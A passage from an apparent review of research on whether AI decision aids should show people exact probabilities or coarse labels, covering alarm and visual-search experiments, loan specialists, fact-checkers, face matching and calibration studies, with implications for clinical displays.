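The designer needs to know how harmful each kind of error is, because this determines the cut-off. If the treatment threshold were 20% instead of 50%, someone relying on the AI alone would also treat patients scoring 50 to 74, and the recommended cut-off would move from 75 to 50. In the loan experiment, the researchers weighted both errors equally by paying the same bonus for each correct approval and each correct refusal, but a hospital has no agreed figure for how the harms compare.

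The model also uses one treatment threshold for everybody, although patients' thresholds differ. The doctor with a = 0.6 who starts at 30% might have a patient who would want treatment only above 60%. With a single cut-off at 50, her estimate rises to 52% and she doesn't treat. If the patient scored above 75, the correct probability was 85%, and with the four bands her estimate would have risen to 67% and she would have treated. In that case the label leads her to the wrong decision, even though it corrected her decision for a patient with the same findings and a different treatment threshold.

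The bias also has to be stable across people and displays. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate from their data on loan specialists that about 45% would do better with a cut-off other than the standard one. They propose choosing a cut-off for each person based on that person's past decisions. That would be awkward in a hospital, where two doctors treating the same patient could see opposite labels.

Estimates of the exponent vary widely. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) fit one exponent to the AI's evidence and another to the person's own. For lay people checking facts, the exponents were 0.8 for the AI and 1.6 for their own evidence. The paper compares these with 0.26 and 0.87 from an earlier study of professional radiologists. At a threshold of 50%, only the ratio of the two exponents matters, which is 0.5 for the lay people and 0.3 for the radiologists.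 Both groups therefore gave the AI too little weight relative to their own evidence, the radiologists because they discounted the AI and the lay people mostly because they gave their own evidence too much weight. With an exponent of 0.3, the doctor who starts at 30% in the example would treat nobody under any of the displays, because even a score above 75 raises her estimate only to 48%.

A person may also weigh words and numbers differently. Suppose a doctor who starts at 20% applies a = 0.6 to numerical bands but a = 2 to the word "high". She makes the right decision at every score with the bands, but with a cut-off at 50 she reaches 85% and treats patients she shouldn't. The general model allows for such a doctor, but her decisions with numbers would poorly predict her decisions with a label.

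Doctors may also learn to weigh the AI correctly, in which case a cut-off chosen to offset their old bias only withholds information from them. Agarwal and colleagues make a related calculation for a different remedy, exaggerating the score for people who underweight it. They predict that fact-checkers would be right 74.7% of the time if they took the exaggerated scores at face value. Once they had learned what the scores meant, this would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% they achieved with unexaggerated scores.

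### The case for showing the full score

Agarwal and colleagues start from a different quantity, V(x), which is how often a person gives the right answer after seeing a calibrated probability of x. V(x) reflects the effects of that person's biases, their own evidence and any loss of effort, so the designer doesn't have to model these separately. Anyone who has records of decisions made with the full score can estimate it.

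To predict the effect of a category from V, they assume that only the stated probability matters. Of the patients labelled "high" in the table, 46% are ill. Under the assumption, the wording and the spread of scores behind the label make no difference, so a doctor who knows this figure is right as often with "high" as with "46%". A person who applies a fixed exponent can satisfy the assumption if her own evidence is independent of the AI's given the truth. The simplified rule in the worked examples satisfies it, so the assumption alone doesn't rule out a benefit from labels.

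The argument for the full score also requires V to be convex. A curve is convex if its value at the average of two points is never above the average of its values at those points. Someone with no evidence of her own who always picks the likelier answer is right 70% of the time when shown a score of 30% or 70%, but only 54% of the time when shown 46%. Of the 250 patients labelled "high", she would be right for 175 if shown the two separate bands and 135 if shown only the label. Merging scores can't raise accuracy when V is convex, so the designer should show them all.

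For a single biased person, V may not be convex. Suppose she has no other evidence and says "ill" only when the AI gives at least 75%. At 74% she says "not ill" and is right 26% of the time, while at 75% she says "ill" and is right 75% of the time. Merging the scores just below this jump with higher ones can help her, and Dreyfuss and Hoong's labels work this way. When private evidence varies across many cases, the jumps occur at different scores, and the overall curve can be smooth and convex even though everyone is biased. Agarwal and colleagues found it approximately convex for their fact-checkers.

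They accept that this may not hold elsewhere. If people underweight the AI most when it is very confident, the designer should show moderate scores exactly and merge the extreme ones at each end. If the AI's information makes people put in much less effort, it may be better to merge the moderate scores and show the extreme ones, which also differs from a simple split into "high" and "low".

Three levels can give nearly the same accuracy as the full score. The fact-checkers' curve was nearly three straight lines, and merging scores along a straight line loses nothing. Agarwal and colleagues therefore predicted an accuracy of 73.2% with three levels and 73.5% with the full score. *Coarse Information Design* (Lyu, Suen and Zhang, 2023) gives a general rule for placing a limited number of cut-offs when the curve is convex. Each cut-off should lie at the average position of the curve's bend between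 the two neighbouring messages, so that none is wasted on a stretch where the curve is straight.

### Where the two papers disagree

Dreyfuss and Hoong object that the assumption behind V fails when the person and the AI rely on the same facts. Agarwal and colleagues themselves give an extreme example, in which a person's own evidence always matches the AI's exactly. If a message covers only cases that the AI scores at 50%, she can do no better than guess. If it covers an equal mix of cases scored 0% and 100%, she can tell which is which from her own evidence and is always right. Both messages give an average of 50%, so V would need two different values at 50%.

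Agarwal and colleagues can reply that the correlation between the fact-checkers' own assessments and the AI's was only 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones, and that V predicted accuracy well under most other displays. V underestimated people's accuracy without the AI by about 2 percentage points, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also easy for people. They add that the full score would still be best under a weaker assumption, where both the average and the spread of the scores behind a message matter, as long as a corresponding form of convexity holds.

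The papers also differ in what they assume the person contributes. In the loan experiment, the AI had all the information that the specialists had, so the best decision was to follow it. Agarwal and colleagues observe that, in that case, automation would do better than any display. When they recalculated their own results as if the aim were to get people to agree with the AI, the curve was no longer convex and the best display had two levels, with a cut-off at about 52%. When the aim is accuracy, they would let the AI decide the cases in which it is confident and show people the full score for the rest. Dreyfuss and Hoong rule this out because they want a person to make every decision.

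How much a doctor knows that the AI doesn't depends on the task. A radiologist and an AI that read the same scan share most of their evidence, which is closer to the loan experiment. A GP who has examined the patient and heard her history knows things that the AI doesn't, and a label that makes the GP follow the AI more often will sometimes lead the GP to disregard that knowledge. The theoretical case for two levels is therefore strongest when the clinician has the least information beyond what the AI has.

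## Laboratory experiments on alarms and visual search

Operators in control rooms and cockpits often have little information beyond an alarm, and this is the situation in which the theoretical case for a two-level display is strongest. Psychologists have compared two-level alarms with more finely graded ones since the 1980s. The researchers usually use invented tasks and untrained participants, so that they know the right answer to every case and can control how good the aid is.

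### Alarms with more than two levels

Engineers tend to make alarms sensitive enough to catch almost every problem. When problems are uncommon, most of the alarms are false, and operators start to respond late or not at all. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect.

In 1988 Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested a possible remedy, the likelihood alarm, which has intermediate levels that show how likely a real problem is. The experiment had only four participants, who did a tracking task while watching four numbers and judging whether the numbers came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" state. The likelihood alarms helped them divide their attention between the two tasks and didn't necessarily add to their mental load.

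In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (2014), Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk had 44 master's students run a simulated chemical plant. Each student handled 100 containers, about 30 of them faulty, while doing sums to order chemicals. Students couldn't inspect the containers, so the alarm was their only evidence. They lost the same number of points for a needless repair as for a missed fault, so a repair was worthwhile only if the chance of a fault was above 50%.

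All three alarm systems produced 68 alerts but divided them differently.

| System | Alert | Number of alerts | Share with a real fault | Alerts answered, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Students made the most wrong decisions with two levels and the fewest with four. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs, and the number of missed faults didn't differ significantly.

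The two-level alarm did badly partly because its cut-off was in the wrong place for this decision. Only 43% of its alerts were real, so the best policy was to ignore it and miss all 30 faults. With three levels, a student who answered only the red alerts would have made 18 errors (2 needless repairs and 16 missed faults). A fourth level could not reduce that total, because half of the amber alerts were real and answering them would have created as many errors as it prevented.

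The students nevertheless did better with four levels than with three, mainly because they stopped responding to the weakest alerts. Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that the students had reduced the four levels to two, treating yellow like green and amber like red. If so, a two-level alarm with a stricter cut-off should work just as well.

A later experiment in Berlin tested this with 60 students and the same plant. It added a two-level alarm that went off only for what the four-level system would have marked amber or red. By itself, this alarm missed more faults than the other systems, but the students who used it missed the fewest. They responded to its alarms consistently, whereas students with the more sensitive two-level alarm ignored many real ones. The stricter alarm also gave the best overall separation of faulty from sound containers.

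The result agrees with the theory about when a single cut-off has no disadvantage. It also means that comparing several levels with one badly placed cut-off can't show whether any difference is due to the extra levels or the bad placement.

An extra alarm level can also save effort when people can check alerts for themselves. In an earlier experiment with the same plant, half of the 60 participants could open a picture that showed whether a container was faulty. Among them, those with a two-level alarm checked 92% of alerts, while those with three levels checked 92% of the amber warnings but only 37% of the red alarms. Both groups made equally few wrong decisions about the containers, but people with three levels completed more chemical orders.

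### How people combine an aid's verdict with their own evidence

Clinicians usually have evidence of their own, such as the scan in front of them. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) analysed systems like this, where an automated monitor alerts a person who then looks at the case herself. They used signal detection theory, which treats the person's impression of a case as a single number that tends to be higher when what she is looking for is present. She answers "present" when the number exceeds her own cut-off.

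In 1985, Robinson and Sorkin proposed the contingent cut-off model, in which people move this personal cut-off according to the aid's verdict. If the aid gives "present", a radiologist needs less evidence of her own to call a finding present, and if it gives "absent", she needs more. How far she should move her cut-off depends on how reliable the aid is.

The usual measure of performance in these experiments is d′ ("d-prime"), which shows how well someone tells the two kinds of case apart:

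d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the sensitivity defined earlier, and the false-alarm rate is one minus the specificity. The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Suppose a radiologist reports a tumour in 84% of scans that contain one and in 16% of scans that don't. Since z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1, her d′ is about 1 − (−1) = 2. An aid with 93% hits and 7% false alarms has a d′ of about 3, and someone who is guessing has a d′ of 0.

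The next table shows what she could achieve with this aid if half the scans contain a tumour, both kinds of error are equally bad, and her mistakes are unrelated to the aid's.

| What she does | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges alone | 84% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Moves her cut-off half as far as she should | 93% | 7% | 3.0 |
| Copies the aid every time | 93% | 7% | 3.0 |
| Moves her cut-off as far as she should | 95% | 5% | 3.3 |
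| Combines her evidence perfectly with the aid's exact score | 96% | 4% | 3.6 |

If she moves her cut-off only half as far as she should, she does no better by looking at the scans herself than by copying the aid. The last two rows show that if she already uses the aid's verdict well, the exact score can reduce her errors from about 5% to 4%. This gain is small compared with what she loses by giving the verdict too little weight.

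The better strategy, the full shift, also leads her to accept more of the aid's wrong verdicts (63%, compared with 37% if she shifts half as far). She is still right more often overall, because the aid is usually right. A display is therefore not necessarily better because people accept fewer wrong verdicts when using it.

### Graded and two-level marks in visual search

Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious places on a medical image. It can put the same mark on every place above a cut-off, or vary the mark with the strength of the evidence. Psychologists compared the two kinds of mark in three experiments with 15, 12 and 15 untrained observers.

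Each screen had six patches of coloured dots. The dots tended towards red in a target patch and towards blue-green in the others. Observers picked the patch that looked most like a target and rated on a six-point scale how likely it was to be one. The simulated software used evidence that was independent of the observers' but equally good (a d′ of 2.5).

With two-level marks, a grey ring appeared around any patch above the software's cut-off. These rings marked 90% of targets and 10% of other patches. With graded marks, every patch had a ring, which was more turquoise where the evidence was stronger. In the first experiment, observers were better at telling screens with a target from screens without one when the rings were graded (area under the curve, p = 0.017). They took about the same time with both kinds of mark.

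The second experiment varied the cut-off and how common targets were. Observers did better with graded rings than with a lenient cut-off that marked 95% of targets and 20% of other patches. The advantage of graded rings over a stricter cut-off, which marked 80% of targets and 5% of other patches, was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), but with only 12 observers, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference. The results were similar whether half or a tenth of the screens contained a target.

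When targets were rare, observers missed more of them, and graded rings did not prevent this. People who search for rare things, including radiologists and airport screeners, tend to need more evidence before they report one. The observers did too, whichever kind of ring they saw.

The graded rings also marked unlikely patches as unlikely, so their advantage could have come from helping observers rule patches out. The third experiment tested this with a display that graded only the patches above the cut-off and left the rest plain. This display also did better than two-level marks (p = 0.036). Grading every patch raised the area under the curve by about one more percentage point, which was not significant. Software could therefore keep its current marks and vary their colour, without shading the whole image.

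The researchers called the benefit modest and expected false marks to remain a larger problem. If 1,000 mammograms include 5 cancers, and the software finds all 5 but also makes 500 false marks, only about 1% of its marks are right. Grading could help a reader decide which marks to look at first, but even at the experiment's 10% rate, targets were 20 times as common as cancers are in this example.

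### An experiment in which the extra detail made no difference

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, used a simpler task. On each trial, participants saw a square of blue and orange dots, 52% of them in one colour, and decided which colour was more common. An aid gave the right colour 93% of the time. In the first experiment, with 40 participants, it also showed a number for the strength of its evidence, such as "Orange 2.14". In the second, 37 new participants saw only the colour. In the third, 36 new participants saw both the colour and the number, and earned points for right answers. Participants learned after every trial whether they had been right.

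The aid improved performance in all three experiments. In the first, hits rose from 82% to 90% and false alarms fell from 14% to 10%. On average, d′ rose by 0.48 in the first experiment, which showed the number, by 0.55 in the second, which left it out, and by 0.58 in the third, which showed the number and points. The gain was 0.07 larger without the number than with it (95% interval −0.27 to 0.41).

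That interval is wide compared with the benefit available. In the first experiment, perfect use of the number would have given a d′ only 0.31 higher than perfect use of the colour alone. The comparison therefore only just rules out the full benefit, and a smaller one remains possible. The comparison with theory gives a clearer result, because participants performed far below what they could have achieved with even the colour alone.

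Bartlett and McCarley calculated how well each participant would have done under seven strategies. The table shows how far each prediction exceeded participants' actual d′ across all three experiments.

| Strategy | What the person does | Prediction minus actual d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Averages the two sources of evidence, giving the better one more weight | 1.00 |
| Equal weighting | Averages them with the same weight | 0.92 |
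| Optimal contingent cut-off | Moves her cut-off as far as the aid's reliability justifies | 0.69 |
| One is enough | Answers "orange" if either she or the aid does | 0.46 |
| Best decides | Leaves every decision to whichever is more accurate | 0.29 |
| Probability matching | Follows the aid in 93% of disagreements | 0.11 |
| Coin flip | Settles disagreements at random | −0.27 |

Only the first two strategies use the strength of the aid's evidence. Equal weighting does almost as well as optimal weighting, so participants didn't need to know exactly how much better the aid was. Most of them would have done better even by following the aid blindly, since it was usually more accurate than they were.

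Probability matching predicted d′ most closely, but participants didn't seem to be using it, because their answers favoured the aid much less than it predicts. More plausibly, they used a contingent cut-off but shifted it too little, by 0.54 standard deviations after "orange" and 0.60 after "blue", when the best shift was about 1.19. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that participants disregarded the aid's number to save effort, although a simple rule would have helped, such as following the aid in a disagreement only when its number was high.

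Another model, which assumed that each person followed the aid in a fixed share of disagreements however sure she was of her own answer, fitted their data equally well. *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection* (Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues, 2023) compared the two models at two levels of task difficulty. A mixture of the two fitted best, in which people moved their cut-off too little on some trials and deferred to the aid on others. People can therefore give an aid too little weight on average and still accept some of its verdicts without weighing their own evidence.

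*Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2020) reports that people made nearly the best possible use of an aid whose accuracy was close to chance, but used a highly reliable one inefficiently. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 participants, performance fell furthest below the optimum when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when people have most to gain from relying on the aid.

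### Changing the form of the number

Participants knew that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right, but not how much more likely, which may be why they ignored "2.14". Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, therefore tried other formats with the same dots and another 93% reliable aid. Along with the colour, some participants saw the raw value, a likelihood ratio or a confidence rating. In a further experiment, some saw the aid's confidence described in words, either alone or with a visual scale.

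Performance was similar with all of these formats and well below the optimum. Each format gave a verdict and some indication of its strength, so the experiments compared ways of presenting graded evidence. The results give reason to doubt that translating a score into a likelihood ratio or a phrase is enough to make people use it well.

*Numerical versus graphical aids for decision-making in a multi-cue signal identification task* (Szulc and Fletcher, 2024) compared a numerical aid with a graphical one. Its 30 participants used three moving gauges to decide whether a signal was hostile. Compared with having no aid, both aids helped participants tell the signals apart, raised their trust and reduced their workload. Participants were no less accurate with the graphic than without an aid, and they tended to answer faster, though the difference in speed fell just short of statistical significance.

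The aid in that experiment had already combined the gauge readings with the overall frequency of hostile signals in the statistically best way, so participants had less reason to weigh its output against their own judgement than people in the dot experiments, where the aid had separate evidence. The study also had no two-level display, so it compared two ways of showing an aid's output but did not test whether a category would have done as well.

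### Why graded evidence helped in some tasks

The position of the evidence on the screen may explain much of the disagreement. In the search experiments, the ring or coloured symbol was next to the patch it described, and both were visible together. In the 2017 dot experiments, the aid's number appeared for one second before the image, so participants had to remember it and combine it with an impression of colour.

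*Selective Access to Decision Support as a Function of Event Uncertainty* (Ben Yaakov, McCarley and Meyer, 2025) tested this more directly. On each trial, participants could choose whether to see an aid, which gave them a separate two-level cue, a separate likelihood, or a likelihood built into the display of what they were judging. They performed best with the built-in likelihood. The separate likelihood contained more information than the two-level cue, but participants asked for it less often and performed worse with it.

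The separate likelihood did worse partly because people didn't look at it. A clinical system that always shows its score would avoid that problem, although a doctor can still disregard a percentage in the corner of a screen. An imaging system can shade a suspicious area on the scan itself, but a score computed from a patient's whole record has no matching area to shade, so the benefit of building evidence into an image may not carry over to it.

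Graded evidence is also easier to use in visual search than in the single-image task. If each of five harmless patches has a 10% chance of being marked, there is a 41% chance that at least one will be. An observer can't tell from identical marks which marked patch has the strongest evidence, but she can compare the shades of graded marks without knowing what probability each shade stands for. In the single-image task, she could compare the number only with her own impression.

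However, people do not necessarily use an aid well in visual search tasks. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* again found that people performed below the statistical ideal when looking for targets in luggage. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft studied people managing uninhabited vehicles. They found that making the automation's workings more transparent helped people judge when to follow it, but information about its confidence did not.

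The studies also recorded answers differently. The search experiments used a six-point scale, which can register a change from "maybe a target" to "probably a target", while the dot experiments recorded only "blue" or "orange". If graded evidence made people's confidence more appropriate without changing their answer, the effect would have appeared only in the search experiments. For a doctor deciding whether to order a scan, such a change in confidence matters only if it changes her decision.

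### Differences from clinical work

Psychologists often defend the use of untrained observers by noting that experts show some of the same habits, such as missing more targets when targets are rare. This is a stronger reason to apply the findings on search to radiologists than to apply the findings on numbers. A radiologist may know from long experience which of her own impressions to trust, whereas a student judging coloured dots for 45 minutes does not. But the students in the dot experiments learned after every answer whether they were right, while a doctor may wait months to find out or never find out.

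In the search and dot experiments, the aid's mistakes were also independent of the participant's by design. An AI and a radiologist who read the same scan can both miss a faint tumour or be misled by the same shadow, so a second opinion from the AI adds less than the models predict. Similarly, a GP who combines an AI's score with facts already in the record may count the same evidence twice.

In the dot and alarm experiments, both kinds of error counted equally, so a 50% threshold was correct for every case. Participants had no reason to apply different thresholds to different cases, so the experiments couldn't measure one of the main advantages statisticians claim for exact values.

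## Experiments on taking advice from an AI, with lenders and lay people

In the dot and alarm experiments, the researchers simulated the aids and designed their errors. Several newer experiments use the output of a real AI model on real cases, such as loan applications or photographs of faces. Most keep the model the same and change only what people see, so a difference in accuracy between groups can be attributed to the display.

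### A label that helped loan specialists

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested their theory of coarsening on 149 American loan specialists, who had worked in the field for 12 years on average. The specialists judged simplified versions of real applications to the lender Home Credit. Each application gave the size of the loan, the applicant's age, income and time in their current job, and three credit scores. Specialists earned ten cents each time they approved an applicant who, according to the lender's records, had repaid on time, or refused one who had not.

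Each specialist made ten decisions with each of five displays, in random order. One display had no AI output, and one showed the AI's estimate of the probability of repayment. The other three showed only a message such as "Yes, this applicant's AI score is above 50", with a cut-off of 30, 50 or 70. The specialists could look up how accurate the AI was.

| What the specialist saw | Correct decisions |
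|---|---|
| No AI output | 67.8% |
| Probability | 69.8% |
| Above or below 30 | 68.8% |
| Above or below 50 | 73.8% |
| Above or below 70 | 66.6% |

With the label that used a cut-off of 50, specialists were right 4.0 percentage points more often than with the probability (95% interval about 0.7 to 7.3) and 6.0 points more often than without the AI. After the researchers adjusted for which applications each person saw, the advantage over the probability was 2.9 points and still statistically significant. Specialists also decided about 7% faster with this label than with the probability, taking 42.6 seconds per application.

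The label seems to have worked by correcting under-reliance. When specialists saw the probability, they gave too much weight to their own impression of the applicant. With the cut-off at 50, they mostly followed the label if their own estimate of the chance of repayment was between about 40% and 90%, and overrode it if they felt surer than that. Most of the gain came from approving applicants they might otherwise have refused and who repaid.

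The labels with cut-offs at 30 and 70 did no better than having no AI. A cut-off at 70 gives a "No" to an applicant who scores 60 and will probably repay, while a cut-off at 30 gives a "Yes" to one who scores 40 and probably won't. The specialists partly allowed for this, since they approved more of the applicants labelled "Yes" when the cut-off was higher. Even so, they did 3.2 points worse with the cut-off at 70 than with the probability. A hospital that replaced a percentage with a label could therefore lose about as much from a badly placed cut-off as it would gain from a well-placed one.

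The position of the cut-off must have contributed to the gain, because all three labels used the same wording and only one helped. The wording may also have contributed, since "Yes" sounds like advice to approve the loan and a bare probability doesn't.

Once the AI's score was known, a specialist's own estimate did not improve predictions of repayment. Approving every applicant with an AI score above 50 and refusing the rest would have been right 82% of the time. The experiment could therefore show a benefit from reducing under-reliance, but it could hardly have shown harm from over-reliance.

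The label with a cut-off at 50 helped specialists somewhat more if they thought they had little to add. Compared with the probability, it raised accuracy by 3.6 points among those who rated their own private information below the median and by 2.2 points among those who rated it above. With only about 75 people in each half, this difference could easily be due to chance.

At the end, the researchers let the 149 specialists choose a display. Sixty-nine chose the probability, 45 a label and 35 no AI. About half of those who had done best with a label chose the probability. When asked where they would put a cut-off, many picked a score above 50, which would give a less useful label than the one the theory recommends. Dreyfuss and Hoong suggest that this is because lenders train their staff to pick out the clearly good applicants.

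### Fact-checkers who did equally well with less detail

Agarwal and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on a task where people could contribute information of their own. Members of the American public judged whether statements from Wikipedia were true, and could search the web before answering. The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment took place in 2024. It had no internet access, and by itself it was right about 73.3% of the time.

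Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, estimated V, the curve of people's accuracy at each AI score, and then tested its predictions on new participants. They had preregistered this second stage, with 2,000 people judging eight statements under each of several displays.

One display showed the AI's exact probability that the statement was true. A coarser display instead showed one of three figures (24%, 57% or 81%), each the average for a range of scores. A display with no AI assessment showed only that about 65% of all the statements were true. Every participant used all of these displays, for different statements.

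People were right 72.3% of the time with the exact probability, 72.5% with the three figures and 68.9% without an assessment. The 0.2-point difference between the exact and the coarser display was well within chance (p = 0.72). The experiment was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a 1.4-point difference, so it would very probably have detected a gain as large as the loan specialists' 4 points. People also took about the same time with both displays, around 45 seconds per statement.

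This result is better evidence about the number of levels than about labels. Agarwal and colleagues showed the three levels as percentages to avoid any effect of wording, so participants still saw a number, such as "81%". They did not test verbal labels such as "likely true", or a display with only two levels.

They also tested their proposal to let the AI decide the statements it was confident about. Accuracy rose to 74.9% when people saw the AI's exact probability for the remaining statements and was 74.7% when they didn't. The AI's probabilities for those statements were all between about one third and two thirds, so they gave people little reason to change their minds.

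### Why coarsening helped lenders and not fact-checkers

The two experiments are compatible because they compared the exact score with different displays. The label that worked best for the loan specialists had two levels and no number, while the coarser display shown to the fact-checkers had three levels and kept the numbers. The tasks also differed in how much a better display could have helped.

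Loan specialists who saw the probability were correct about 12 percentage points less often than the AI alone, a gap they could have closed by always agreeing with it. The fact-checkers were only 1 point behind their AI, partly because their own knowledge and searches made up for some of the advice they wrongly rejected. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that a statistical model combining each participant's stated probability with the AI's would have been right 75.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the participants across both stages. By that estimate, participants would have gained about 2 points by weighing the same evidence perfectly.

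Agreeing more with the AI didn't always make the fact-checkers more accurate, either. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, and so could do no better than guess, they were right 62% of the time. When it gave less than 33% or more than 69%, they would have done better to copy it. A label that pushed them towards the AI's answer at every score would have made them more accurate on statements with these high or low scores, but less accurate on those scored at 50%.

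The fact-checkers underweighted the AI mainly because they overrated their own evidence. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. To explain why their results differ from earlier ones with radiologists, Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals tend to know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. The experiment did not test this hypothesis. If it is right, a display designed to correct amateurs' mistakes may not suit doctors.

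The fact-checkers also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the displayed probability was 100% than when it was 50%. This made their own evidence slightly worse, mostly for statements that the AI labelled false with high confidence. A doctor who sees "98%" might similarly cut short an examination. A label such as "high" wouldn't distinguish that case from a doubtful one, but other experiments would have to test whether it would make doctors examine patients more or less carefully.

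Human judgement adds less as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues repeated their calculations with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, which was right about 86.4% of the time with web access. They predict that people who saw its exact probabilities and made every decision would be right 83.0% of the time. If people decided only the 14% of statements on which the model was least sure, and the model decided the rest, accuracy would be 86.7%, hardly better than leaving everything to the model. Fact-checking is now more like the loan task, in which a person can do little better than agree with the AI. These predictions assume that people respond to a given probability in the same way whichever model produces it.

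### A number beside the verdict

Many systems show a number as well as a category, in the hope that a weak score will warn people that the category may be wrong. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*. They asked 75 people to judge whether two photographs showed the same man. Participants always saw the AI's verdict, "match" or "mismatch", and for half of the 160 pairs they also saw the AI's similarity score for the two faces, as a percentage. They answered on a six-point scale from "definite mismatch" to "definite match".

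Adding the percentage raised accuracy by 1.13 points. The gain came only from pairs on which the AI was right (p < 0.001). On pairs where the AI was wrong, people did slightly worse with the percentage, though not significantly (p = 0.10). They were also more likely to call their answer "definite". So the percentage made people a little more inclined to accept the AI's answer, but didn't help them catch its mistakes.

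A number beside a label can work as a warning only if people know which values are doubtful. The software called a pair a match if its similarity was at least 60%, and most of its mistakes were close to that cut-off. Someone who knew this could have looked harder at a pair with a similarity of 58% or 63%. But 63% similarity doesn't mean a 63% chance that the photographs show the same man, and a person who didn't know the cut-off couldn't tell that the pair was close to it.

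The experiment had little power to detect whether the percentage changed how people responded to the AI's mistakes, because each person saw only six wrong verdicts with the percentage and six without it. Kokje and colleagues also describe two earlier face-matching experiments, neither of which found that similarity scores improved overall accuracy. In one, people saw the score as well as the verdict. In the other, they saw only the score, and their answers varied more with the strength of the AI's evidence and were less biased. This suggests that a number may encourage people to think more when it is shown alone than when it follows a verdict, but this compares separate experiments with different proportions of matching faces.

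### Recovering from the AI's wrong answers

Multiple-choice puzzles show more clearly what happens when an AI is wrong, because researchers can choose items on which it fails. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to work out the missing piece of a pattern in each of ten visual puzzles. Twenty people worked alone. The other 80 saw an AI's answer, which was right for six puzzles and wrong for four. Twenty of these people saw only the answer, 20 also saw a written explanation, 20 also saw a heat map of the parts of the picture that had influenced the AI, and 20 also saw the AI's probability for every option.

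When the AI was wrong, people who saw the probabilities found the right answer most often, in 37.5% of cases, compared with 16.2% for people who saw written explanations. The differences among the four groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). Each group made only 80 decisions about wrong AI answers, so the two percentages represent 30 and 13 decisions.

The study also used one AI model for the answers shown with written explanations and another for those shown with probabilities or heat maps, so the AI mistakes in one group may have been easier to spot than those in another. Failing to recover from a wrong answer is also not the same as over-reliance, because people who worked alone solved only 24.6% of the puzzles. Many of those who accepted a wrong answer would not have found the right one by themselves.

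A second experiment by Cohen and colleagues used the same AI model for nearly all of the information on the screen. Eighty people answered logic questions from the American law school admission test, again with an AI that was right six times in ten. The next table shows what changed when people saw the probabilities, compared with seeing the AI's answer alone.

| Result | Answer alone | Answer and probabilities |
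|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer when it was right | 62.5% | 55.0% |
| Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | 27.5% | 35.0% |
| Right answers overall | 48.5% | 47.0% |

On average, the people who saw probabilities corrected more of the AI's mistakes but also rejected more of its correct answers. Because the AI was right more often than wrong, the two changes together slightly lowered their accuracy. The differences are small for groups of 20 and could be due to chance.

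Written explanations had opposite effects in the two experiments. On the logic questions, the group given explanations accepted the AI's right answers most often (89.2%) and recovered from its wrong ones most often (47.5%). On the visual puzzles, the group given explanations recovered least often. People can check a verbal argument step by step more easily than a description of a pattern. The results do not support a general rule that probabilities protect people from an AI's mistakes.

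In the visual puzzles, people left some of the information in the probabilities unused. Cohen and colleagues considered a rule that used the AI's answer when its most likely option was far enough ahead of the next, and the person's answer otherwise. This rule would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the people who saw the same probabilities. The researchers devised the rule after the experiment, so it might do less well on new puzzles.

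### What people learn from a display

A display can also affect how well people later judge without the AI. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* tested this with 300 novices, who judged how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They practised on 100 cells and learned the right answer after each one. They then judged 100 more, and after each judgement saw the output of an AI that was right 94% of the time. Finally, they judged a new set without AI or feedback.

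All participants saw output from the same model, in one of three forms. A hundred people saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy because its developers had trained it to imitate people's uncertainty. Another hundred saw probabilities corrected to match its accuracy, and more than four in five of these probabilities were at most 10% or at least 90%. The remaining hundred saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

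Only the cautious probabilities improved people's later calibration. In the group that saw them, calibration error, the average squared gap between the probabilities people gave and how often the cells were blasts, fell from 0.063 to 0.041. That is a drop in the typical gap from roughly 25 percentage points to 20. The error hardly changed in the other two groups.

The improvement came from a general loss of certainty. At first, almost half of all answers were at most 10% or at least 90%, far more extreme than the novices' ability justified. Those who had seen the cautious AI gave such answers less often afterwards, but showed little sign of having learned which cells were hard to judge. All three groups became slightly better at telling blasts from other cells, by about 3 or 4 points, with no clear difference between the groups.

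People therefore learned nothing about how sure to be from either the categories or the well-calibrated probabilities. Near-certainty about most cells is justified for an AI that is right 94% of the time, but not for a novice who is right 70% of the time, and the novice learns nothing useful by copying it.

Participants saw the AI's output only after they had given an answer they couldn't change, so the experiment didn't measure how any of the displays affected decisions made with the AI's help. The display that is best for learning may be worse for deciding the case in hand. If the AI shows 70% for a cell when the true chance is 95%, a person who takes the figure literally will give the AI's prediction too little weight. The researchers mention earlier work in which people decided more accurately when an AI overstated its certainty. They recommend keeping the accurate probability available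 and saying when a teaching display has altered it.

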